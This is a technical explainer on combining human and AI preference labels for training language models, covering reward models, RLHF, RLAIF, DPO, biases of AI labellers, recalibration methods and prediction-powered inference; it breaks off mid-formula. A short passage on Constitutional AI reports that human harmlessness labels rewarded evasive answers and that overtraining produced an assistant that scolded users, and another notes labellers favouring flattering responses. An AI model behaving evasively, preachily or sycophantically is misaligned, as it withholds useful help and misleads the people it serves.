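# Combining human and AI preference labels: correcting bias, choosing what people label, and weighing cost against error

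## Human labels, AI labels and how a model learns from them

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge considered better. Developers use these labels to train language models and to compare one model with another. The judge can be a person or another language model. Labels from people are slow and costly to collect. A model can produce them cheaply and in almost any number, but its choices differ systematically from people's. Methods that combine the two aim to benefit from the large number of AI labels while keeping the result faithful to what people would choose.

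*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. The first response, from Flan-T5-XXL, gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The second, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person judging the pair preferred the second response.

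That choice is one human label, written Z. Z = 1 means the judge prefers the first response and Z = 0 means the second, so here Z = 0. An AI labeller reads the same prompt and responses and gives its own label, Ẑ. A typical project has n human labels and a much larger number, N, of AI labels. The comparisons with both labels form the doubly labelled sample, and the agreement rate is the share of them on which Z and Ẑ match.

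A label records which response the judge chose, but not why. GPT-4's answer is correct, but it is also longer and more cautious. An AI labeller that picked the response that was right about who the president was would give Ẑ = 0, and so would one that always picked the longer response.

### Turning choices into scores

Two people who read the same pair may disagree, so statisticians treat a label as the outcome of a chance event. The usual model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives each response a hidden score r and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between the scores:

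P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If r₁ = 2.39 and r₂ = 1.00, the difference is 1.39 and σ(1.39) is 0.80, so the first response wins four comparisons in five. Adding ten to both scores would not change this win rate. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores, and a score of 2.39 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

The model also assumes that all judges share the same scores. A probability of 0.80 could mean that every person picks the first response 80% of the time, or that four people in five always pick it and the fifth never does. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between judges can bias the estimated scores and produce a model that fits its intended users badly.

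A reward model is a network that learns to predict these scores. Developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with a small layer that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. They then train it to give the preferred response the higher score. The training loss for each comparison is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the preferred response and r_l is the score of the other. The loss is 0.22 if the preferred response scores 1.39 higher than the other, and 1.61 if it scores 1.39 lower.

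### Training on the scores: RLHF, RLAIF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to change how a language model writes. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book that shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They collect human preference labels and fit a reward model to them. Finally the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

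average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that π gives to responses have moved from those of π_ref, and β controls how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only a limited range of text. Training pushes π towards responses that score well, including those that do so only because the reward model is wrong about them. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average over its data and still lead to poor results, since optimisation steers π towards responses where the reward model's errors are large.

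Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this pipeline but takes the labels from an AI model instead of people. In a common version, the developer shows a language model the prompt and both responses, asks which response is better, and records the probabilities it assigns to the answers "1" and "2". These probabilities form a soft label, such as 0.6 and 0.4, which the developer can use directly or round to a single choice. RLAIF therefore replaces the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that the AI labeller does, and any systematic difference between the two passes into the reward model.

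Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best π multiplies the probability that π_ref gives to each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read this relation backwards. If π is the best model for some reward, then that reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels in the difference between two responses to the same prompt. What remains is the model's implicit margin for the preferred response,

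m = β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)],

with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other. Putting m into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

loss = −log σ(m).

Before training, π equals π_ref, so the margin m is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the margin becomes 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626.

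Each comparison changes the model with a weight proportional to σ(−m), where m is the model's margin in favour of the response labelled as better. The weight is large when the model's ordering contradicts the label, so a wrong label can have a large effect. If the model already favours the response that people prefer by a margin of 2, σ(−m) is 0.12 for a correct label and 0.88 for a wrong one. Explicit reward models are still useful for scoring responses. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that they generally do this better than implicit rewards of the DPO type.

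### Constitutional AI and the first direct comparison

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, was the first project to combine human and AI labels at scale. It trained one preference model, the paper's term for a reward model, on 135,296 human comparisons and 182,831 AI comparisons. People labelled which response was more helpful, and a language model labelled which was less harmful, using one of 16 written principles drawn at random for each comparison.

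Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than assistants trained with human harmlessness labels. The comparison was not quite even, because the human labels came from earlier crowdworkers who simply chose the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasive answers. For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a response that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better instruction. A written principle is also easier to revise than a set of old human labels.

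In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, soft labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. When the AI labeller reasoned in writing before it answered, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated, so the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the trained model improved. Too much training produced an assistant that scolded users or added stock phrases of comfort. People and the AI answered different questions when they labelled the training data, so there was no sample labelled by both that could be used to correct the AI labels.

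The experiment also left open how AI labels compare with human labels on the same task. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google with PaLM 2 models in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one model on human labels (RLHF) and another on AI labels (RLAIF), then asked people to compare both with a baseline that had no preference training. People preferred the RLHF summaries to the baseline summaries 73% of the time, and the RLAIF summaries 71% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. Neither difference between RLHF and RLAIF was statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF responses harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline.

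These results support the use of AI labels on those tasks, with some qualifications. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, about 160 characters against 132, and people tend to prefer longer summaries. After a statistical correction for length, the win rates on summaries fell to 61% for RLHF and 59% for RLAIF. The AI labeller agreed with human labels on 78% of summary comparisons, close to the 73–77% rate of agreement between human annotators, but Lee and colleagues measured the 78% only on comparisons where the human annotator was highly confident. Agreement fell to 63% when the smallest PaLM 2 model did the labelling, so one labeller's agreement rate is a poor guide to another's, especially if the other is a model released years later.

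Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on a simple mix of human and AI labels. People preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. Neither this difference nor the preference between the two models in a direct comparison was significant. This is weak evidence against combining labels in general, because the human labels were already plentiful (the summary dataset held about 92,000 comparisons) and the procedure did not correct the AI labels. Lee and colleagues suggested trying far more AI labels than human ones.

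Large datasets of AI preferences, such as UltraFeedback, have since become common training material. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can often replace preference labels. Lambert describes a newer form of AI feedback in which a language model grades each response against a list of criteria written for that prompt. Liu and colleagues point to 2026 work by Xia and colleagues on recovering human preferences from many biased AI labels and a few human ones. This aim differs from showing that AI labels can stand in for human labels.

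### Random error and bias

How much harm an AI labeller's mistakes do depends on their pattern. Take comparisons between a short response and a long one in which people prefer the short response with probability 0.80. Suppose an AI labeller makes the same choices as people would but then flips each label at random with probability 0.2. The short response now wins with probability

0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68.

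The preference looks weaker, but the order of the responses stays the same, as it does for any flip rate below one half. Someone who knows the flip rate can recover the original preference rate: (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.80. This takes a larger sample, because about 3.8 labels with this flip rate give the same precision as one human label.

Suppose instead that the AI labeller adds 2 points to the score of the longer response. The true difference of 1.39 in favour of the short response becomes 0.61 in favour of the long one, and the short response wins with probability 0.35. Real AI labellers can be biased like this, towards longer responses or towards the response in a particular position.

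The table below shows the effect of training on each set of labels. It uses the exact solution given earlier, with β = 0.1 and a starting model that assigns the two responses equal probability.

| Source of labels | Probability that the short response wins | Score difference in its favour | Trained model's probability of writing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.80 | 1.39 | over 99.9% |
| AI labeller with random flips | 0.68 | 0.75 | 99.9% |
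| AI labeller that favours length | 0.35 | −0.61 | 0.2% |

With enough labels, random flips hardly change what the model learns to write in this example. The bias towards length reverses what the model learns, and a low β turns a moderate error in the labels into an almost total error in the model.

Collecting more AI labels reduces the variance of the estimate but not its bias. With 10,000 labels from the length-favouring labeller, the estimate would be 0.35 with a standard error of 0.005, which is 0.45 too low. A sample of only 100 human labels would give 0.80 with a standard error of 0.04. Random flips also bias the estimated probability, by 0.12, but this is harmless to anyone who only needs to know which response is better.

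These labellers can have similar accuracy even though they make different errors. Where people prefer the longer response with probability 0.80, the length-favouring labeller picks it with probability 0.97. If most people prefer the longer response in half the comparisons and the shorter one in the other half, this labeller agrees with the majority 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the labeller with random flips.

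### Three uses of a scarce human label

Suppose a developer has 50,000 AI labels and can afford 500 human ones. One option is to use the human labels to measure and correct the AI labels' bias. The developer draws 500 of the AI-labelled comparisons at random, asks people to label them too, and takes the average of Z − Ẑ. This estimates the AI labels' average error, which the developer can use to correct a win rate or a training objective built on all 50,000.

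The developer can also use the human labels to improve the AI labeller. For example, if people agree only 70% of the time when the labeller gives a probability of 0.90, the developer can adjust its probabilities before using them. The adjustment applies to every comparison the AI labels, including future ones. However, it can only remove errors that show up in the quantities the developer adjusts for, such as the labeller's probabilities. Measuring the remaining errors on the same 500 labels used for the adjustment will make them look smaller than they are.

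The simplest use of human labels is to replace individual AI labels with them. This fully corrects 500 comparisons and leaves the other 49,500 unchanged, so it is worthwhile only when the developer can tell which AI labels are likely to be wrong and would do the most damage. Comparisons chosen this way are harder than average, so a plain average of Z − Ẑ over them would misstate the AI labeller's bias on the rest.

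## Measuring and recalibrating the AI labeller

To find out how an AI labeller errs, a developer has both people and the AI label a random sample from the task, then compares their labels. The agreement rate alone does not show the direction of the errors.

Suppose two AI labellers, A and B, judge the same 1,000 comparisons between a longer and a shorter response. People prefer the longer response in exactly half of them, and each labeller disagrees with people on 200. A wrongly picks the longer response 100 times and the shorter one 100 times. B wrongly picks the longer response all 200 times.

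| | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks longer, people prefer longer | 400 | 500 |
| Picks shorter, people prefer longer | 100 | 0 |
| Picks shorter, people prefer shorter | 400 | 300 |
| Picks longer, people prefer shorter | 100 | 200 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 100% |
| Specificity | 80% | 60% |
| Share of comparisons in which it picks the longer response | 50% | 70% |

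Sensitivity is the labeller's agreement rate on the comparisons where people prefer the longer response, and specificity is its agreement rate on those where they prefer the shorter. Together they determine how often the labeller picks the longer response. If people prefer it with probability p, the labeller picks it with probability

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

A picks the longer response as often as people do only when p is 0.5. Its errors cancel in the table because people there happen to be evenly split. If people preferred the longer response 70% of the time, A would pick it 62% of the time and B would pick it 82% of the time.

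These two rates reveal a bias towards length because the developer sorted each pair by length in the example. If the developer instead sorts each pair by the order in which the labeller saw the two responses, the same calculation reveals a bias towards one position. The developer therefore has to repeat the calculation for each feature of interest, such as length, position, topic or the model that wrote the response.

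Researchers often report Cohen's κ, which adjusts the agreement rate for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It does not separate the two labellers either. Chance agreement is 50% for both, so both have a κ of 0.60.

Published values of κ also need careful interpretation. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons judged by human experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time, but its κ was only 0.511. The paper attributes gaps of this size to chance agreement, but for evenly balanced choices between two responses, 84.9% agreement gives a κ of 0.70. The paper's agreement rate excludes comparisons that people called ties, while its κ apparently includes them, which probably explains much of the difference between 0.70 and 0.511.

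### How many comparisons a measurement needs

The 95% margin of error for an agreement rate a measured on n pairs is about 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n). For 80% agreement on 200 pairs, this is ±5.5 percentage points. For 80% agreement on a subgroup of 20 pairs, it is ±17.5 points, so the subgroup's true agreement rate could be from about 62% to 98%.

A sample of 200 pairs also leaves the direction of the errors uncertain. With 80% agreement, it contains about 40 errors. A labeller with no length bias would wrongly pick the longer response in 14 to 26 of them about 95% of the time. Even a split of 26 to 14 would therefore not be clear evidence of bias, although it means the labeller picked the longer response 6 percentage points too often. The same sample would easily reveal labeller B's bias, because all 40 of its errors would be in the same direction.

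Measuring ten separate groups to within ±5.5 points takes about 2,000 human labels. A developer with a few hundred labels has to choose in advance which groups matter most. Searching many small groups for the largest error will usually find an error that is large by chance.

### Which biases recent measurements have found

Position bias is the easiest to measure because it needs no human labels. The developer shows the labeller each pair in both orders. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 63%. Both models gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, so consistency is not evidence that a labeller is unbiased. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a point of an even split. GPT-5.4 was 8 points from an even split and the older GPT-4o was 4.5 points from it, so newer models were not always less biased.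 Averaging a labeller's probabilities over both orders makes the result independent of position but doubles the number of calls.

Length bias is harder to measure because a longer response can also be a better one. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instead used pairs in which one response was an edited version of the other. Most of its five models favoured longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When the shorter response was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five preferred the complete response in 88–100% of cases. A near-zero correlation over ordinary pairs therefore does not rule out a preference for padding. *Judging the Judges* also found that judges differed in which model family they preferred and did not always favour their own.

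*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features of responses: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. The researchers asked a language model to rewrite a response with more of one feature, then to rewrite the result without that feature. Comparing two rewritten versions reduces the chance that the rewriting itself affects the verdict. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three general-purpose language models.

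The models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this a miscalibration rate, although it measures disagreement and does not involve stated probabilities. The general-purpose models preferred the more flattering response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

A strong preference for a feature is a bias only if people do not share it. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs, because people usually preferred the list too. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The pairs exaggerate one feature on purpose, so these rates measure a labeller's sensitivity to that feature, not how often it errs on ordinary responses.

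### How disagreement among people limits agreement

No labeller can match every human label if people disagree. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response in every comparison. A labeller that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, and no labeller can do better. Two randomly chosen people agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. An AI labeller can therefore agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

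The highest possible agreement rate also depends on how disagreement is spread across comparisons. If two people agree 80% of the time, the highest possible rate is between 80% and 89%. It is 80% if everyone agrees on three fifths of the comparisons and people split evenly on the rest, and 89% if people split in the same proportion on every comparison.

This limit may explain why newer models have improved so little on MT-Bench. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, in which strong models agreed with people on over 80% of comparisons, about as often as experts agreed with each other. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reached 83.2% on MT-Bench, and the best model of early 2026 reached 85.1%. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which response is objectively correct, GPT-4o reached 66.7%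 and the best 2026 model reached 96.4%. Models have become much better at recognising correct answers, but they may already be close to the limit on contested preferences.

A developer can raise the limit by asking several people about each comparison. If 80% of people prefer the first response, a majority of three randomly chosen people will prefer it about 90% of the time. Asking three people triples the number of human labels per comparison and changes the target from what a random person would choose to what most people would choose.

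Disagreement among people is less of a problem when the AI labeller gives a probability. If 80% of people prefer the first response, the right probability is 0.80, and single labels from different people average out to that figure over many similar comparisons.

### Matching stated probabilities to human choices

AI labellers often state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the rate at which people make that choice. To estimate this rate, the developer fits a function to a sample labelled by both people and the AI.

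Platt scaling uses a function with two adjustable numbers. If s is the stated probability that people prefer the first response, the recalibrated probability is

q = σ(a × log(s / (1 − s)) + b).

The developer chooses a and b to minimise the average of the log loss −[Z log q + (1 − Z) log(1 − q)], which is large when q is close to 1 but Z is 0, or the reverse. A value of a below 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5. The number b corrects a constant lean towards one position. When b is fixed at 0, the method is called temperature scaling.

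If people agree only 70% of the time when the labeller outputs a probability of 0.90, as in the earlier example, then fixing b at 0 gives a = 0.386. An output of 0.99 then becomes 0.85, and 0.60 becomes 0.54. Bai and colleagues used a cruder correction, setting limits of 0.4 and 0.6 by hand.

Isotonic regression can fit any curve in which a higher stated probability never leads to a lower recalibrated one. Suppose the labeller states 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 on 40 comparisons each, and people make the predicted choice 50%, 62%, 58%, 70% and 85% of the time. The rates of 62% and 58% are out of order, so the algorithm merges those two groups, gives both their average of 60%, and leaves the other rates unchanged. This flexibility helps when the errors follow an unusual pattern, but each step of the function is estimated from only part of the sample. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*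 (2026), a study of recalibration across domains, fitted both methods and kept probabilities between 0.000001 and 0.999999, since the log loss is infinite when a prediction of exactly 0 or 1 turns out wrong.

Calibration that corrects the average label can leave other statistics wrong. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined AI judges that rate occupational work, counting a rating of 7 or more as acceptable. Before calibration, the acceptance rates were off by a median of 24 percentage points. Isotonic calibration removed almost all the error in the average rating, but acceptance rates were still off by 10.7 points. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly reduced that error to zero. For preference labels, this is a reason to keep the recalibrated probabilities as soft labels instead of rounding them to 0 or 1.

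In the same audit, a constant prediction made without the AI judge also had no average error, so good calibration does not show that a labeller can tell better responses from worse ones. A labeller that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated if people prefer the first response half the time, but its labels give no information about which response is better.

### Calibration within groups

A single recalibration function can miss a large bias. Suppose labeller B assigns a probability of 0.80 to whichever response it picks. Its choices match people's 80% of the time, so it is already calibrated on average, and Platt scaling would change nothing. But people agree with only 500 of the 700 choices where it picks the longer response (71%), and with all 300 where it picks the shorter one.

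Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a labeller's probabilities to be accurate within many groups at once. For labeller B, this means lowering the probability it gives its choice to 0.71 when it picks the longer response and raising it to 1 when it picks the shorter. The recalibrated probabilities imply that people prefer the longer response in 700 × 0.71 ≈ 500 comparisons, which is the correct total. Rounding each probability to a choice would bring back the original 700. Response length is enough to correct the total, but not to identify which 200 choices were wrong.

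*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) handled length more simply. It fitted a model that predicts trusted labels from the AI score and response length, then applied isotonic regression to the model's output. Including length improved the ranking of systems in the paper's experiments. This approach works if the developer already knows which feature causes the bias.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) introduced CaLLM, a method that also looks for groups the developer has not named. The AI labeller gives a probability f that people prefer the first response. A language model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. CaLLM subtracts one embedding from the other and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. An algorithm based on decision trees then uses these numbers and f to find groups of comparisons where people's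 choices differ systematically from f, and adjusts f for those groups.

The method defines the bias in a group g as the largest average error over any band of stated probabilities:

bias = max over bands of |average of (Z − f) within the group and band|.

If the developer names the group, multicalibration guarantees that

bias ≤ α × τ / P(group and band), where τ² = E[g f(1 − f)].

Here g is 1 for comparisons in the group and 0 otherwise, α is the tolerance that the algorithm achieves, and the bound uses the band that makes the right-hand side largest. Suppose α = 0.02, f(1 − f) averages 0.2 within the group, and the smallest band holds half of the group's comparisons. The bias is then at most 5.7 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of all comparisons, and at most 18 points for a group that makes up 1%. The guarantee is therefore weak for rare groups. It also holds only if the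 fitted probabilities meet the tolerance α on the whole population, not just on the sample.

The bound has additional terms for groups that the developer does not name. One term multiplies how much of the labeller's error the embeddings fail to capture by how much of the group's membership they fail to capture, so it is small if either quantity is small. If the embeddings capture neither, a large bias can remain. Suppose people prefer the first response 75% of the time in one half of the comparisons and 25% of the time in the other. A labeller that always predicts 50% is calibrated overall but wrong by 25 percentage points in each half, and the algorithm cannot correct this if the embeddings do not distinguish the halves.

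The study tested CaLLM on five datasets, with Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B as the labeller. It divided each dataset into five parts, using four to fit the correction and the fifth to test it. The table shows the error for the worst length group. This error is the largest cumulative gap between people's choices and the stated probabilities over any range of probabilities. "Groups named" means that the researchers gave CaLLM the length, position and model family of the responses.

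| Dataset | Labels for fitting | Length error, raw | Length error, CaLLM | Length error, groups named | Agreement: raw, Platt, CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 59,000 | 22.5% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 63%, 64%, 69% |
| Chatbot Arena | 43,000 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 63%, 65%, 68% |
| PPE | 8,200 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 64%, 65%, 67% |
| RewardBench | 2,400 | 13.1% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 86%, 88%, 93% |
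| MT-Bench | 570 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 12.3% | 79%, 80%, 81% |

CaLLM reduced errors related to length, position and family more than Platt or temperature scaling did in all 14 cases that the study could measure. This is the fairest comparison because all three methods used the same labels. With Qwen 2.5-7B as the labeller, CaLLM also had lower errors than the bias-specific methods in 10 of 12 cases.

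The large gains came from thousands of labels. With about 570 labels on MT-Bench, the length error fell only from 16.2% to 13.5% and the family error hardly changed. RewardBench shows larger gains with 2,400 labels, but those labels record verified correctness, not people's preferences. The study reports no strong evidence of miscalibration after recalibration in 12 of the 14 cases. On MT-Bench, however, there was no strong evidence of miscalibration for any of the three biases even before recalibration, because the dataset was too small to provide it.

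The higher agreement rates may come partly from learning a new model of people's preferences, because CaLLM gives its algorithm the embeddings of both responses and up to 59,000 labels. A comparison with a reward model trained on the same embeddings and labels would show how much the original AI labels contribute, but the baselines do not include one.

### Training the labeller on human labels

A developer can also train the labeller itself instead of adjusting its output. In 2024, Mahan and colleagues did this with GenRM, short for generative reward model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to take a prompt and two responses and produce the label of the preferred one. In another version, the model wrote out its reasoning first. They sampled several chains of reasoning for each comparison and used DPO to make those that led to the correct label more likely than those that did not.

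DPO training raised the reasoning model's agreement with held-out UltraFeedback labels from 67.8% to 73.9%, about the same as a conventional reward model. On RewardBench, which it had not trained on, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.9%. The benefit of reasoning was clearer after training on mathematics, code and logic. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the version with reasoning then scored 87.2% and the version without it 70.8%, while a conventional reward model did worse than chance.

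UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model, so the experiment shows that a labeller can learn to match another source of labels, not that it learned people's preferences. General-purpose models have since scored higher. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 95.6% on RewardBench without special training as a judge, although the scoring procedure differed.

Training can also target a known bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs to a reward model's training data in which the version with more padding, jargon or another exaggerated feature was always labelled worse. The model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while its accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same. Because the added labels follow a rule instead of people's choices, they could create the opposite bias where people do like the feature, as they often do with lists.

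### Combining several AI labellers

Averaging several AI labellers reduces the errors specific to each one much more than the errors they share. If the errors of seven labellers have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the error of their average has 57% of the variance of a single labeller's error, compared with 14% if the errors were independent. Averaging does not reduce a bias towards length that all seven share.

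Human labels can show how much weight each labeller deserves. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) combined ten AI judges, each of which scored responses on a different quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. The best single judge explained 35% of the variation in the target scores, the plain average explained 50%, a linear rescaling explained 54%, and a small neural network explained 58%.

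The target scores came from a language model that played 14 different people, so the experiment does not show how well the combination predicts real people. It does illustrate the effect of disagreement among the personas. A learned combination explained 58% of the variation when Sprejer and colleagues used one randomly chosen persona's score as the target, and 70% when they used the average of all 14.

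More flexible methods of combining AI judges need more human labels. Seven judges that each pick one of two responses can produce 2⁷ = 128 patterns of votes. A table that stores the human preference rate for each pattern can represent any interaction between judges, but 500 human labels provide only about four per pattern. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared such tables with simpler weighted combinations on four datasets and at several label counts. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 cases, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The table did better on artificial data in which the correct label depended on six judges jointly, once there were enough labels to cover every pattern.

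Learned weights may also fail on new material. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trained a system to choose and weight judges for each text. Its rank correlation with human scores was higher than that of a fixed group of judges on one held-out summarisation dataset (0.70 against 0.64) but lower on another (0.63 against 0.68).

### Why fitting and measuring need separate labels

The labels used to recalibrate an AI labeller cannot be used to measure its remaining bias, because the fitting procedure has already adjusted its probabilities to match them. Isotonic regression makes the average error on those labels zero, regardless of the error on other comparisons. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) recalibrated AI scores against 330 expert scores and notes that the resulting zero difference holds "by construction".

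The problem grows with the number of groups. Suppose a developer divides 500 human labels into 50 groups of ten and sets the probability in each group to the rate observed there. The error measured on those same labels is then zero in every group. But if the true rate in a group is 0.80, a rate based on ten labels has a standard error of 0.13, so many groups are still wrong by more than ten percentage points.

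Sample splitting solves this by using different labels for each task. The developer might fit the function on 250 labels and measure the average of Z − q on the other 250. If the labeller agrees with people about 80% of the time and its probabilities reflect this, the margin of error is about ±5.0 points, compared with ±3.5 if all 500 labels were used for measurement.

Cross-fitting recovers most of that loss. The developer divides the 500 labels into five parts of 100, fits the function on four parts, and uses it to predict the labels in the fifth. Doing this once for each part gives each of the 500 comparisons a prediction from a function fitted without its label. The average of Z − q over all 500 then measures the remaining bias, which the developer can subtract from an estimate. For comparisons with only an AI label, the developer averages the predictions of the five functions.

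Comparisons that share a prompt should stay in the same part of the data, as they did in the CaLLM study. Otherwise the function could be fitted and tested on the same prompt, and appear to predict people's preferences on new material when it has only learned their preferences about that prompt.

Choosing between methods also uses up labels. If a developer tries 42 combinations of judges and keeps the one with the lowest error, that low error is probably partly luck. Zhu and colleagues therefore use one set of labels to decide the order in which to add judges, another to fit each combination and a third to choose between the combinations. In their experiments, they keep a fourth set for the final test. The error that selection can add grows roughly with √(log C / n), where C is the number of candidates and n is the number of labels used to choose. Quadrupling n halves this term, while cutting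 the candidates from 42 to 21 reduces it by only about 10%.

An uninformative labeller isn't useful, even if separate labels make the measurement trustworthy. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, combining cross-fitted AI predictions with human labels gave confidence intervals 2–12% wider than using the human labels alone. A simple model based on word frequencies in the responses did about as well as the AI judges.

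## Correcting a win rate with a small human sample

Model A's win rate against model B is the share of comparisons in which people prefer A's response. It is the simplest quantity to correct because it is an average of labels. Let Z = 1 when a person prefers A's response and Ẑ = 1 when the AI labeller does. The true win rate, θ, is the average of Z over all comparisons of interest, and p is the average of Ẑ.

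Suppose the two models are equally good, so θ = 50%. The AI labeller picks A in 85% of the comparisons where people prefer A (its sensitivity, q1 = 0.85) and picks B in 70% of those where people prefer B (its specificity, q0 = 0.70). It therefore picks A with probability

p = 0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.575.

With 10,000 AI labels, the standard error is √(0.575 × 0.425 / 10,000) ≈ 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 56.5% to 58.5%, so a developer who relied on these labels would be very confident that A is better.

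Suppose the developer draws another 200 comparisons at random and has both people and the AI label them. The human labels alone give an unbiased estimate of the win rate, but its standard error is √(0.25 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The methods below combine the 200 pairs of labels with the 10,000 AI labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, starts from an identity:

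average of Z = average of Ẑ − average of (Ẑ − Z).

The 10,000 AI labels give a precise estimate of the first average on the right. The 200 doubly labelled comparisons give an estimate of the second, which is the AI labeller's bias. The PPI estimate is the difference between the two:

PPI estimate = (mean of Ẑ over the N AI labels) − (mean of Ẑ − Z over the n doubly labelled pairs).

Suppose people prefer A in 108 of the 200 pairs (54%) and the AI picks A in 120 of them (60%), so the AI's rate is 6 points too high. If the AI picks A in 57.5% of the other 10,000 comparisons, the PPI estimate is 57.5 − 6 = 51.5%.

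This estimate is unbiased no matter what errors the AI labeller makes, as long as the 200 comparisons are a random sample from the same task. The same subtraction works for other averages, including the average training loss.

The standard error depends on how much Ẑ − Z varies. In this example it is +1 in 15% of comparisons, −1 in 7.5% and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.225 − 0.075² = 0.219. The standard error of the PPI estimate is

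√(0.244 / 10,000 + 0.219 / 200) = 0.033,

or 3.3 points. This is only slightly better than the 3.5 points from human labels alone, because the AI's error varies almost as much as the human label itself (0.219 against 0.25).

PPI can even be worse than ignoring the AI. If people are evenly split and the AI errs equally often in both directions, the variance of Ẑ − Z equals the disagreement rate. At 70% agreement, the variance is 0.30 and the standard error rises to 3.9 points. In this balanced case, PPI helps only when agreement is above about 75%.

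### Choosing how much weight to give the AI labels

The PPI formula can be rearranged as the human average plus an adjustment:

PPI estimate = mean of Z + (mean of Ẑ over the N AI labels − mean of Ẑ over the n pairs).

In the sample above, the AI picked A in 60% of the 200 pairs but in only 57.5% of the other comparisons. This suggests that the 200 pairs happened to favour A, so PPI lowers the human average of 54% by the full 2.5 points. If the AI's choices are only weakly related to people's, that adjustment is too large.

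PPI++, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic introduced later in 2023, multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ. Any fixed λ keeps the estimate unbiased, since the two AI averages have the same expected value. The variance is

Var(Z)/n + λ² Var(Ẑ)(1/n + 1/N) − 2λ Cov(Z, Ẑ)/n,

where Cov is the covariance between the two labels. This is smallest at

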